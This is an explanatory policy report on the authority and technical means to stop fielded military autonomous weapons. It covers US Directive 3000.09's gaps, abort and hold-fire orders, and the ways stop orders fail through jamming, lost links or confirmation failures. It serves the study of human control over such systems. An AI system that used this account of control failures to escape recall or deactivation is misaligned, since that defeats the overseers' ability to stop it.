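# Authority to recall, disable or destroy military autonomous systems in the field

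## What it takes to stop an autonomous weapon after launch

An autonomous weapon can pick out and attack a target that no person has chosen. Armed forces have used limited versions for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles heading for ships and bases. Newer ones include drones that search an area of ground for something to hit. Most public debate about these weapons is about who approves their use and how much human judgment that approval requires. Stopping a weapon after launch is a separate problem, which arises if the weapon malfunctions or the situation on the ground changes. It requires a person with the authority to give the order and a weapon that can receive the order and carry it out.

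### Four kinds of stop order

A stop order is any order that ends what a fielded system is doing, where "fielded" means in operational use rather than in tests or exercises. The mildest is an abort, which ends a single attack and leaves the system in use. The Switchblade 600, a small American munition that launches from a tube and circles before it strikes, has an abort function called "wave-off". Seapower's *AeroVironment Unveils Improved Version of Switchblade One-Way Attack Drone* says operators can use it at any time if they spot non-combatants too close to the target. The manufacturer's page for the newer version, AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*, lists wave-off together with re-attack, so the munition is still in the air after an abort and can attack again.

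A recall orders the system to break off its mission and return or land, which many munitions cannot do. Deactivation switches off the whole system, or only its weapon functions, so that it can no longer attack. A drone with only its weapon functions off can still fly home, but one that is switched off entirely comes down wherever it is. Destroying the system, either with equipment on board or by shooting it down, is irreversible and drops debris on whatever is underneath.

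An order to withdraw a system from service bars the use of the whole type, usually because of a fault, but does not by itself stop a weapon already in flight. Still, a fault that leads a commander to stop one weapon may also affect the rest of its type. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon. Thousands of copies of one program may well fail in the same way, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. A commander who has just stopped one malfunctioning drone therefore has reason to worry about all the others of that type in operation.

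### The three US categories

The usual terms for these weapons come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. No newer version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so this section uses the January 2023 definitions.

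An autonomous weapon system is any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from an operator. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Harpy flies over a wide area, looks for radar signals and dives into the radar it finds. Its operators need to know only roughly where enemy radars might be.

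An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and attacks targets by itself, but its design lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, is one example. Michael Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a person normally controls the gun directly, but the operator can turn on an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track. The operator also has an override switch to stop it.

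A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Scharre's example is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars. It needs no further input after launch, but the operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar for it to be useful.

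These categories mostly describe who picks the target. Only the operator-supervised definition includes an ability to stop the weapon, so a semi-autonomous missile may be beyond anyone's control a second after launch, and an autonomous drone may have an excellent radio link. The common shorthand, used in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) for members of Congress, obscures this by describing the categories as human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, with "out of the loop" meaning full autonomy. But the directive defines operator-supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous ones, so "autonomous" cannot simply mean "unstoppable". Horowitz would drop the loop language because it suggests continuous oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack.

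Hardware alone does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, as Just Security recounts. The Altius is thus reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could be an autonomous one. If a force later dropped the requirement for that final decision, the same drone could attack without the operator's approval, and the operator's ability to interrupt it would matter far more.

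### An example: civilians enter the search area

Suppose a unit launches a hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. It can fly at 120 km/h for up to 40 minutes. It looks for enemy vehicles in an area the unit has set and chooses for itself which one to hit. A radio link connects it to the unit. After launch, the unit learns that civilians have entered the search area.

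The figures are close to those of real equipment. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Datasheet* (2024) gives a loitering speed of 113 km/h and an endurance of at least 40 minutes. At 120 km/h, the hypothetical munition covers 2 km a minute, or 80 km in a full 40-minute flight. If the news arrives ten minutes after launch, the munition can fly for another 30 minutes, or 60 km, and could dive at any point.

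The munition has not failed under the directive, which defines a failure as, roughly, a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as designed. Its attack could still be one that nobody wants. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks on such weapons, the United States said that even an attack on an authorised target can be an "unintended engagement" if the facts change significantly between authorisation and attack, for example because of a ceasefire. The arrival of civilians among the targets seems at least as strong a case, since the directive's definition of "unintended engagement" also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States had listed monitoring a weapon, and stopping it if circumstances change, among the precautions that "might be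 feasible", which leaves considerable discretion over whether to take them.

Semi-autonomous weapons can have the same problem. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, and someone may have to decide that while the drones are in the air.

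An abort order would stop the loitering munition's current dive but leave it searching among the same civilians. A recall would be best if the munition could land safely, but single-use weapons often cannot. Deactivating or destroying it would prevent a deliberate strike, but about 15 kg of airframe and explosive (the weight of a Switchblade 600) would still fall to the ground.

### Six stages between the fault and the stop

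Whichever order the unit picks, six things have to happen in turn.

1. Someone notices the fault, or the change in circumstances. This fails if the weapon sends back no useful picture of what it is doing, or if the report about the civilians reaches a headquarters that does not know a munition is up.
2. Someone with authority decides to stop the weapon. This fails if the person who knows about the problem may not give the order, and the person who may give it is out of reach.
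3. The unit sends the order. This fails if the transmitter is damaged or switched off, or if the weapon has flown out of range.
4. The weapon receives the order and authenticates it, meaning that it checks that the order really comes from its own side. This fails if jamming drowns the signal, or if the codes do not match and the weapon rejects a genuine order.
5. The weapon acts on the order. This fails if the original fault has also disabled the part that should respond, or if the munition is too far into its final dive to pull out.
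6. The sender gets confirmation. This fails if the return link is down, and the unit then cannot tell a stopped weapon from one that never heard the order.

If noticing and deciding together take eight minutes, the hypothetical munition flies another 16 km before anyone transmits a command, and even a perfect radio link would not shorten that delay. More generally, according to Scharre, the harm a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how much time passes between the start of the failure and when a person can correct it.

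The first stage can be much slower than it sounds. Scharre's main illustration is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. A power station is far more complicated than a small drone, so these times do not apply to drones. But the operators were trained and were watching their instruments, some of which were wrong or hidden from view. A crew that relies on a drone's own status reports could face a similar problem, with at most 40 minutes to work out what was wrong.

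A weapon can also act too fast for a person to supervise it effectively. Scharre compares the problem to grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control". The Phalanx has an automatic mode because people are too slow for the job, so an operator who sees it fire at the wrong target may be able to prevent the next burst but probably not the first. Supervision is still worth having because it limits the damage, but it cannot be relied on to prevent the error.

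Without confirmation that a weapon has stopped, friendly troops would have to treat the area as if it were mined, even if the weapon never attacks anyone. Scharre credits John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer responds to commands.

### Why autonomy makes stopping harder

When a remotely piloted weapon loses its radio link, its operator can no longer choose targets. The aircraft may crash or fly on, but nobody can use it to begin a new attack. Some recent weapons can continue an attack without the link. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target after losing the link, but only one that an operator had already selected.

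An autonomous weapon can start an attack without a working link to its operator. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator where jamming makes radio control impossible. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that engaged retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

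Armed forces want autonomy in large part because it lets weapons work without a communications link. Horowitz wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones, and that the United States is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. But a stop order usually travels over the same kind of link, so an autonomous weapon's owner is least likely to be able to call it off in the conditions that make it most attractive.

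Many ordinary weapons cannot be recalled after launch either. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. In his view, people exercise judgment earlier, when a commander authorises the use of force and an operator fires, as with today's radar-guided missiles. This argument is persuasive for a missile with a short flight, because circumstances have little time to change.

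Relying on the judgment made at launch is less persuasive for a weapon that stays in the air for a long time. By Scharre's figures, a HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while a Harpy flies for more than two and a half hours over a much wider area, possibly with no way to recall it. The judgment made at launch therefore has to hold for over 30 times as long. A hypothetical munition that flies for 40 minutes falls between the two, but even that is ample time for a column of refugees to come down a road.

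The damage a malfunctioning weapon can do depends on its ammunition as well as on time. A Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, and its operators can decide not to launch any more. Scharre also considered a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that carries several missiles, selects its own targets and stays aloft for 8 to 24 hours. If its targeting failed and no order could reach it, it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

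## What US Directive 3000.09 requires and whom it leaves unnamed

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for the new Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public one.

Under the memorandum, the update must fit a wider policy that military AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Stopping a weapon is presumably one such action, but the definition does not specify who would take it. The update must also ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the wider policy is meant to keep companies from being able to disable AI that troops depend on. The White House planned a classified annex to the memorandum on the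 same schedule, so some of the new rules may never become public.

The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Testing matters because a stop function that nobody has tried under realistic conditions may not work when a unit needs it.

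### Requirements for the weapon itself

The 2023 directive's rules on stopping a weapon are nearly all about how the armed forces design and test it and train people to use it. The most concrete rule is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before it continues. The 2023 version added the area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the time limit in the Department of Defense's original 2012 directive.

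If a strong wind pushed the hypothetical munition that can search for vehicles for 40 minutes over the edge of its search area, it would have to break off or request operator input. If jamming had also cut its radio link, it could comply only by breaking off. This requirement is a useful safeguard because it limits how long a mistake can last and how far it can spread, even when nobody can reach the weapon.

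The directive's limits on area and time reflect what people intended at launch. If civilians walk into the search area, its boundary and the time remaining stay the same, so the munition can attack among them without exceeding its limits. Someone would have to send an abort order to stop it. The requirement applies to the engagement, not the whole mission, so a munition that breaks off one attack may stay in the air and look for another target.

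The 2023 directive also slightly softens the wording on testing and training, which in 2012 had to "ensure" that weapons kept to their limits and now only have to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. The newer wording is more accurate, because no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The controls must also give trained operators transparent feedback on the system's status and "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions". The feedback would help with the last of the six stages, in which the sender learns whether the weapon has stopped. The requirement applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including "fire and forget" missiles, which the directive lists as semi-autonomous and which typically take no orders after launch. It therefore cannot mean that every weapon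 must have an off switch that works in flight. For some weapons, the procedures may be useful only before launch.

The "Governable" principle is the closest the directive comes to a general duty to make weapons stoppable. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020 and the department added to the directive in 2023. Under it, the department will build AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle covers systems already in the field and is not limited to operator-supervised weapons.

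The principle applies only to AI, however, and an autonomous weapon need not contain any. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that a Pentagon official made this point when the new directive came out. A simple radar-homing drone with fixed rules might fall outside the principle. The words "unintended behavior" also leave a gap, since a munition that searches for targets among civilians may be working as designed.

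### Monitoring and repairs after fielding

The directive has more provisions for faults found in a weapon already in use. Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. They must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause the weapon to fail, whether in the environment, the data or the way units use it. The armed service that owns the weapon works with the Pentagon's research chief and its director of operational testing to arrange monitoring for changes that call for more tests.

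These provisions cover finding and fixing a fault, but not whether units may keep using the weapon in the meantime. Suppose monitoring shows that the hypothetical munition has begun to mistake harvesters for armoured vehicles, and engineers need nine days to write and test a correction. The directive neither requires a pause during those nine days nor assigns anyone to decide whether units may keep launching the munition.

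Correcting a faulty weapon may require more approval than continuing to use it, because the faulty version would still have its original approval. A modified weapon has to go through the senior review again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ so much that it falls outside that approval. Most small software corrections would probably not require another review, but retraining the munition to recognise a different set of vehicles might.

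### Who approves a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, each time from three officials. Before formal development, they are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior US military officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The second approval is required however the Pentagon bought the weapon, and a prototype that a unit takes into operational use counts as fielded. The 2012 directive also required three approvals at each stage, but one had to come from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs himself.

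Many weapons can skip this senior review and follow ordinary procurement rules. The largest exempt group is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they fire only at equipment, as guns such as the Phalanx do when they shoot at missiles. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 extended this exemption to operator-supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it, are also exempt.

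The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review altogether in cases of "urgent military need", if any one of the officials involved in the two approvals asks. The 2012 text named the three approvers together as the people who could request a waiver, and it did not allow one for the legal review, in which lawyers check whether a weapon is lawful. The 2023 text drops that exception. Lawyers probably still have to review the weapon, because another part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, requires the armed services to arrange legal reviews.

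It is hard to tell how often the Pentagon has used these procedures. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense wrote that possibly no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was not disclosing which weapons it had reviewed. With so little public information about approvals, outsiders are very unlikely to learn whether officials have ever withdrawn one.

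### Who may revoke an approval

The 2023 directive names no official who may revoke an approval or order a weapon in the field deactivated. Its chapter on responsibilities lists the duties of each senior Pentagon post. These include approving, testing, training, monitoring and advising, but not suspending a weapon's use. The flow chart for the senior review ends with an instruction either to proceed or not to develop or field the weapon, and it has no path for an approved weapon that later goes wrong.

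| Decision or task | Who has it under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Approve formal development | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approve fielding | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Waive the senior review | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Monitor for changes that call for more tests | The armed service that owns the weapon, with the research chief and the testing director |
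| Keep use within the approval | Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field of warfare |
| Switch off a weapon's functions | "Trained operators", who must have procedures for it; nobody is named to give the order |
| Revoke an approval | Nobody named |

The directive probably doesn't say who can recall, disable or destroy a fielded system because its drafters saw no need to. It is mainly a policy on building and approving weapons, and military commanders already have authority over the weapons their units use. A commander who can order a launch can order an abort without a Pentagon policy that permits it. The three officials who approved a weapon can presumably reverse their decision, and the Secretary of Defense can overrule them.

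The text offers some support for this reading. Combatant commanders must use these weapons in ways consistent with their "design, testing, certification", operator training and approval. If a weapon no longer behaves as it did in tests, a commander could reasonably conclude that the directive forbids further use. The directive also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and these duties continue after launch.

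Naming a senior official could also do harm. An operator who believed that only an under secretary could order deactivation might spend the munition's remaining half-hour of flight trying to reach one. For a single weapon in the air, the nearest competent person should be able to stop it, and ordinary command authority seems enough to allow that.

It works less well for a fault that affects a whole type of weapon. Suppose two combatant commands, one in the Pacific and one in the Middle East, use the munition that mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles. A unit in the Middle East notices the problem and its commander halts all launches there, but that order does not bind the commander in the Pacific. The service that owns the munition may hold the data needed to explain the fault, but it runs neither operation. The fielding approval still stands, and the directive does not specify whether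 one of the three approvers could withdraw it or all three would have to agree.

The Secretary of Defense could end the confusion with one order to both commands, but someone would first have to tell him about it. The directive makes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for monitoring AI and cybersecurity in these weapons and advising the Secretary on them. But it sets no deadline for this advice and does not require units to report a weapon they have had to stop. The commanders best placed to notice the fault may also be those who most need the weapon, and so have little incentive to report it quickly.

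The number of weapons makes this more pressing. Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary who signed the 2023 directive, also launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. According to DefenseScoop, she stressed that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. Still, purchases on that scale could spread one software fault across several commands.

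The directive's requirement to follow "weapon system safety rules" may fill part of the gap. The directive defines these rules as guidance from a "competent authority" about serious risks of accidents. An armed service could presumably suspend use of a faulty munition under such rules. But the definition does not identify the competent authority, and a fault in target selection does not fit easily into a system designed to prevent accidents.

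### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive had a rule for lost communications, one of the hardest cases, but the 2023 version does not. The rule required the armed forces to design semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned platforms, such as drones, so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone that lost its link while chasing a tank its operator had chosen could finish the attack, but it could not then select and attack a second tank on its own.

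The 2023 version's drafters do not appear to have explained publicly why they removed the rule. Horowitz, whose office led the rewrite, had said in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023), which suggests the drafters did not mean to loosen the policy. They may have thought the rule redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to attack only targets an operator has selected.

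The argument from the definition is fairly strong. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, whatever its manufacturer calls it. The 2023 directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no such mode, so this drone would need both rounds of approval. The old rule was also one of the conditions for using the ordinary approval process rather than an outright ban, so a weapon that failed to meet it could still go to the senior officials for approval.

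The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive differ in how they treat weapons that choose new targets by mistake. A drone might be designed to fly home after losing its link, but have software that sometimes resumes the search for targets instead. Under the 2012 rule, that drone was badly designed because it did what the rule forbade, whatever its designers intended. The 2023 definition depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do, so the drone still counts as semi-autonomous and its behaviour counts as a failure.

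The directive requires the armed forces to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which it expressly defines to include those caused by jamming, spoofing and poor communications. But minimising here means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", a trade-off that the old rule did not allow. The requirement to end an engagement or get operator input still applies, but it protects only against attacks outside the intended time, area and other limits, and an attack on a second tank in the same field two minutes later might well fall within them.

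Together these provisions probably cover most of what the old rule did, but they are harder to check. Under the old rule, a tester could cut the link to a drone and see whether it picked a new target. Under the current provisions, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk of an unintended attack is acceptable, and for a semi-autonomous weapon, people below the level of the senior review usually make that judgment. Restoring one sentence would make the position clear again and would be easy to include in the overdue revision.

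### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover several kinds of equipment that are hard to stop, most obviously mines. A mine explodes when something sets it off, without an operator deciding at that moment, and it can remain dangerous long after the unit that laid it has left. The directive excludes mines and unexploded ordnance completely, so its requirements on time limits, deactivation and monitoring do not apply to them. Separate treaties and policies cover mines.

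The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. This makes sense for a cargo drone, which cannot attack anyone, but less sense for a drone that finds targets and passes their positions to an armed one. An error by the unarmed drone can cause the armed one to strike the wrong place, and shutting down the unarmed drone may be the quickest way to prevent more bad strikes. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The rules on stopping could then apply to the unarmed drone and to the software that connects it to the armed one.

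The third important exclusion is for cyberspace capabilities, such as software that breaks into an enemy's network. Horowitz told reporters that the 2012 directive had already excluded them, that other policies governed them and that the department saw no need to add them (DefenseScoop, 2023). The department may be right, but the directive's public requirements on human judgment and deactivation therefore do not cover a program that spreads by itself, which could be at least as hard to recall as a drone.

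### What Congress requires and may require

Pentagon leaders wrote the directive and can rewrite it, as the memorandum now requires. Congress has so far added mostly reporting duties. The defence act for fiscal 2026 contains a section headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, it also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law, in the context of approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Notice of a waiver helps legislators learn that a weapon has skipped the senior review, but not whether anyone later took the weapon out of use.

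The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act would go much further. The committee finished it on 10 June, five days after the White House ordered the new directive. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the weapons would need methods for intervention or termination, and "fail-safe mechanisms" that let people take manual control. They would also have to let human operators supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data and record how the system selected its targets.

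Applying these requirements to every autonomous weapon would be a large change, because at present only operator-supervised weapons must offer a way to end an attack already under way. A general duty to allow termination would be hard to meet for a missile that takes no orders after launch, or for a drone built to work where jamming blocks all radio signals. Much would depend on which weapons the final definitions covered and whether a timer that ends the mission counted as a method of termination.

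The Senate text would also create an incident repository with data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This is perhaps its most useful provision for faults that affect a whole type of weapon. In the harvester example, officials could compare a report from the Middle East with one from the Pacific and notice that both involved the same software. The repository would not itself give anyone the power to ground the munition, but the people who have that power would be more likely to learn of the problem.

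The draft would also put the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that weapons worked as expected in realistic conditions, but Liang noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The stronger legal duty would be less effective if the office had too few people to carry it out.

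The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and supporters of the draft were not trying to slow autonomous weapons in general. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Interest in the subject had grown after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop its restriction on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in such a weapon.

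The House Armed Services Committee's version would tell the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it has fewer specific requirements and leaves more to the department. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so the provisions on termination and incident records could easily end up as an instruction to consider those subjects.

Congress does not appear to have settled the matter by early December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to the leaders of both committees about the bill in October (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's later summary of defence spending, *Defense, 2027*, still lists the act under its Senate bill number, S. 4784, instead of the public law number it would get on enactment. Until a final text appears, the Senate provisions are proposals,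 and the Pentagon can write its new directive without them.

Another part of the bill could eventually make someone the obvious person to withdraw a faulty type of drone from service. The Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth announced plans for one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials want it to begin work by October 2027. According to their memo, if Congress does not legislate in time, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The officials describe the command's mission as building and sustaining large numbers of unmanned systems. A command that supplied the same drone to every theatre could readily notice a common fault, but it would need explicit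 authority to make the other commands stop using the drone.

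## Who can give the order in the US chain of command

Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves stop orders to the ordinary chain of command. US forces have long experience calling off air strikes and missile launches, which a drone unit can draw on.

### Calling off one attack

The operator can usually stop an attack fastest, because they have the controls. The commander of the unit that launched the weapon can also order an abort, perhaps because of information the operator lacks, such as a report that friendly troops have moved into the area. Neither has to consult the officials who approved the weapon for fielding.

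The best-developed rules on aborting an attack come from close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly ground troops. Several people must agree before such an attack starts. The ground commander decides whether to use the aircraft's weapons, a controller representing that commander briefs the pilot and clears the attack, and the pilot must be sure of the target.

According to Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, any participant in an air attack can call "ABORT, ABORT, ABORT" to make the attacking aircraft break off. The call is an order, since *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, an older list of standard radio words, defines "abort" as a "directive call" to cease an action, attack, event or mission.

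It makes sense for stopping an attack to be easier than starting one, because a mistaken attack can kill the people the aircraft was sent to protect. A mistaken abort often means only a few minutes' delay and another pass, although that delay may seriously harm troops under heavy fire.

This rule is harder to apply to an autonomous munition. A pilot can act on a call from anyone on the radio channel, but a munition responds only to its own control station. A soldier who sees one circling over a column of refugees has to reach its operator, who then has to send the command.

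Before an attack, pilots and the controller sometimes agree on a code to replace the plain abort call. This presumably keeps an enemy on the same frequency from calling off the strike, but a friendly soldier who does not know the code may also be unable to stop it.

The list of radio terms uses the same word for ending an attack and ending a mission. A pilot who is unsure which the caller means can ask. A munition needs separate commands for breaking off a dive and for flying home, so its operator has to know which one the caller wants.

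### Cease fire and hold fire

Air defence crews have a problem closer to that of autonomous weapons, because some of their systems can fire automatically and a missile may be in the air before anyone notices a mistake. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) distinguishes two similar-sounding orders. One is "cease fire", also called "cease engagement", which stops the firing sequence against a particular target. The unit may keep tracking that target, and missiles already in flight may continue towards it. Commanders normally use this order to keep two units from attacking the same target.

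"Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing, usually to protect friendly aircraft or avoid hitting neutral ones. It goes further than "cease fire": "If technically possible, missiles already in flight must be prevented from intercepting."

The definition of hold fire requires a result without specifying the method, so either sending those missiles a self-destruct command or steering them away would satisfy it. The words "if technically possible" exempt crews whose missiles cannot receive commands after launch. One such missile is the Stinger, which a soldier can fire from the shoulder and which homes in on its target by itself.

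Drone units could easily confuse the two orders. Under the air defence definition, an officer who ordered "cease fire" to protect the refugees would let a munition already in flight finish its attack. The correct order would be "hold fire". But both orders are for surface-to-air units, so a drone unit would have to adopt them explicitly or write its own.

The Army's broader air defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), includes another order for systems in automatic mode. "Engage hold" stops a Patriot or THAAD missile battery from automatically attacking one specified target, though missiles already in flight continue. The crew can restrain the system without switching it off, but only if they know which target to protect. A similar order would be little use against a fault that makes a munition classify harvesters as armoured vehicles, because its operators would have to find every harvester before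 the munition attacked it.

Authority over air defence fire belongs first to the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation. That commander appoints an area air defence commander, who can delegate the power to authorise attacks as far down as the leader of a single team. The definition of "hold fire" does not restrict who may give that order. For some short-range weapons, such as those that shoot down rockets and small drones, *FM 3-01* keeps decisions at the lowest level because crews have no time to ask permission.

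An area air defence commander can also restrict many units at once by choosing one of three settings. Under "weapons hold", the strictest, units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper superior. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Commanders can apply a setting to a particular weapon system, so they could in effect suspend one type of air defence weapon across a theatre.

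Such a suspension would be incomplete, because units under weapons hold may still fire in self-defence. That exception is sensible when the danger is a hasty decision by a crew, but less so when the weapon itself is faulty. A unit under attack might use the faulty weapon while friendly aircraft were overhead. An order to stop using a defective type should therefore specify whether units may still use it in self-defence.

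The order might also fail to reach every unit. When an air defence unit loses all contact with its headquarters, it makes its own decisions under the latest published rules of engagement. The manuals call this "autonomous" operation, although people still decide when to fire. If the unit lost contact before headquarters suspended the weapon, its crews could keep using it in good faith.

### Who directs a weapon and who owns it

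For most weapons, authority is divided between the commander who uses them and the armed service that owns them. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force train people and buy and certify equipment. Combatant commanders direct those forces in operations.

A combatant commander has authority over all aspects of military operations, joint training and the logistics a mission needs, and cannot delegate this authority. Officers further down the chain usually have operational control, the authority to organise and employ forces, assign tasks and set objectives. Some have only tactical control, which is limited to directing movements and manoeuvres for a particular mission or task.

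According to *FM 3-01*, operational control normally gives commanders full authority to use forces as they consider necessary. That authority must include leaving a weapon unused. Operational control does not imply authority over logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation or unit training, which service directives govern.

Commanders with operational control can ground a faulty drone within minutes, but that authority alone does not let them make the service rewrite the drone's software or retrain its crews. The service can do both, but it does not run the operation in which the drone is flying. In a coalition, the officer with operational control may come from another country.

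Authority over air defence units is similarly divided. An Army officer commands the unit, while the area air defence commander, who usually leads the air forces in the operation, controls its fire. *FM 3-01* acknowledges that this arrangement "can appear problematic". It resolves the conflict for attacks by allowing the unit's own commander to direct one only within the area commander's rules. No comparable rule appears to settle a dispute between a combatant commander and a service over whether a drone is fit to use.

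### Taking a type out of service

The military services normally withdraw faulty equipment. Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft, once grounded an undisclosed number of planes because of a problem with a part of the ejection system, according to LexLeader's *Ejection Seat Issue Grounds Some Navy Aircraft*. The command does not run combat operations. It grounded the planes as the technical authority and did not have to wait for each squadron to find the fault.

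Grounding works well when an aircraft might crash or endanger its crew. The munition that mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles poses neither danger, so an engineer who checked only its airworthiness would have no reason to ground it. Someone responsible for weapon safety would have to act instead, and the directive does not identify who that is.

Services treat ammunition differently. If a shell explodes too early, they can suspend its lot, or production batch, and tell units to set that lot aside until inspectors have tested it. This handles manufacturing errors efficiently because other lots stay in use. But a software fault affects every munition running the same version, regardless of when it was made. To find them all, the service needs a record of which version each one runs.

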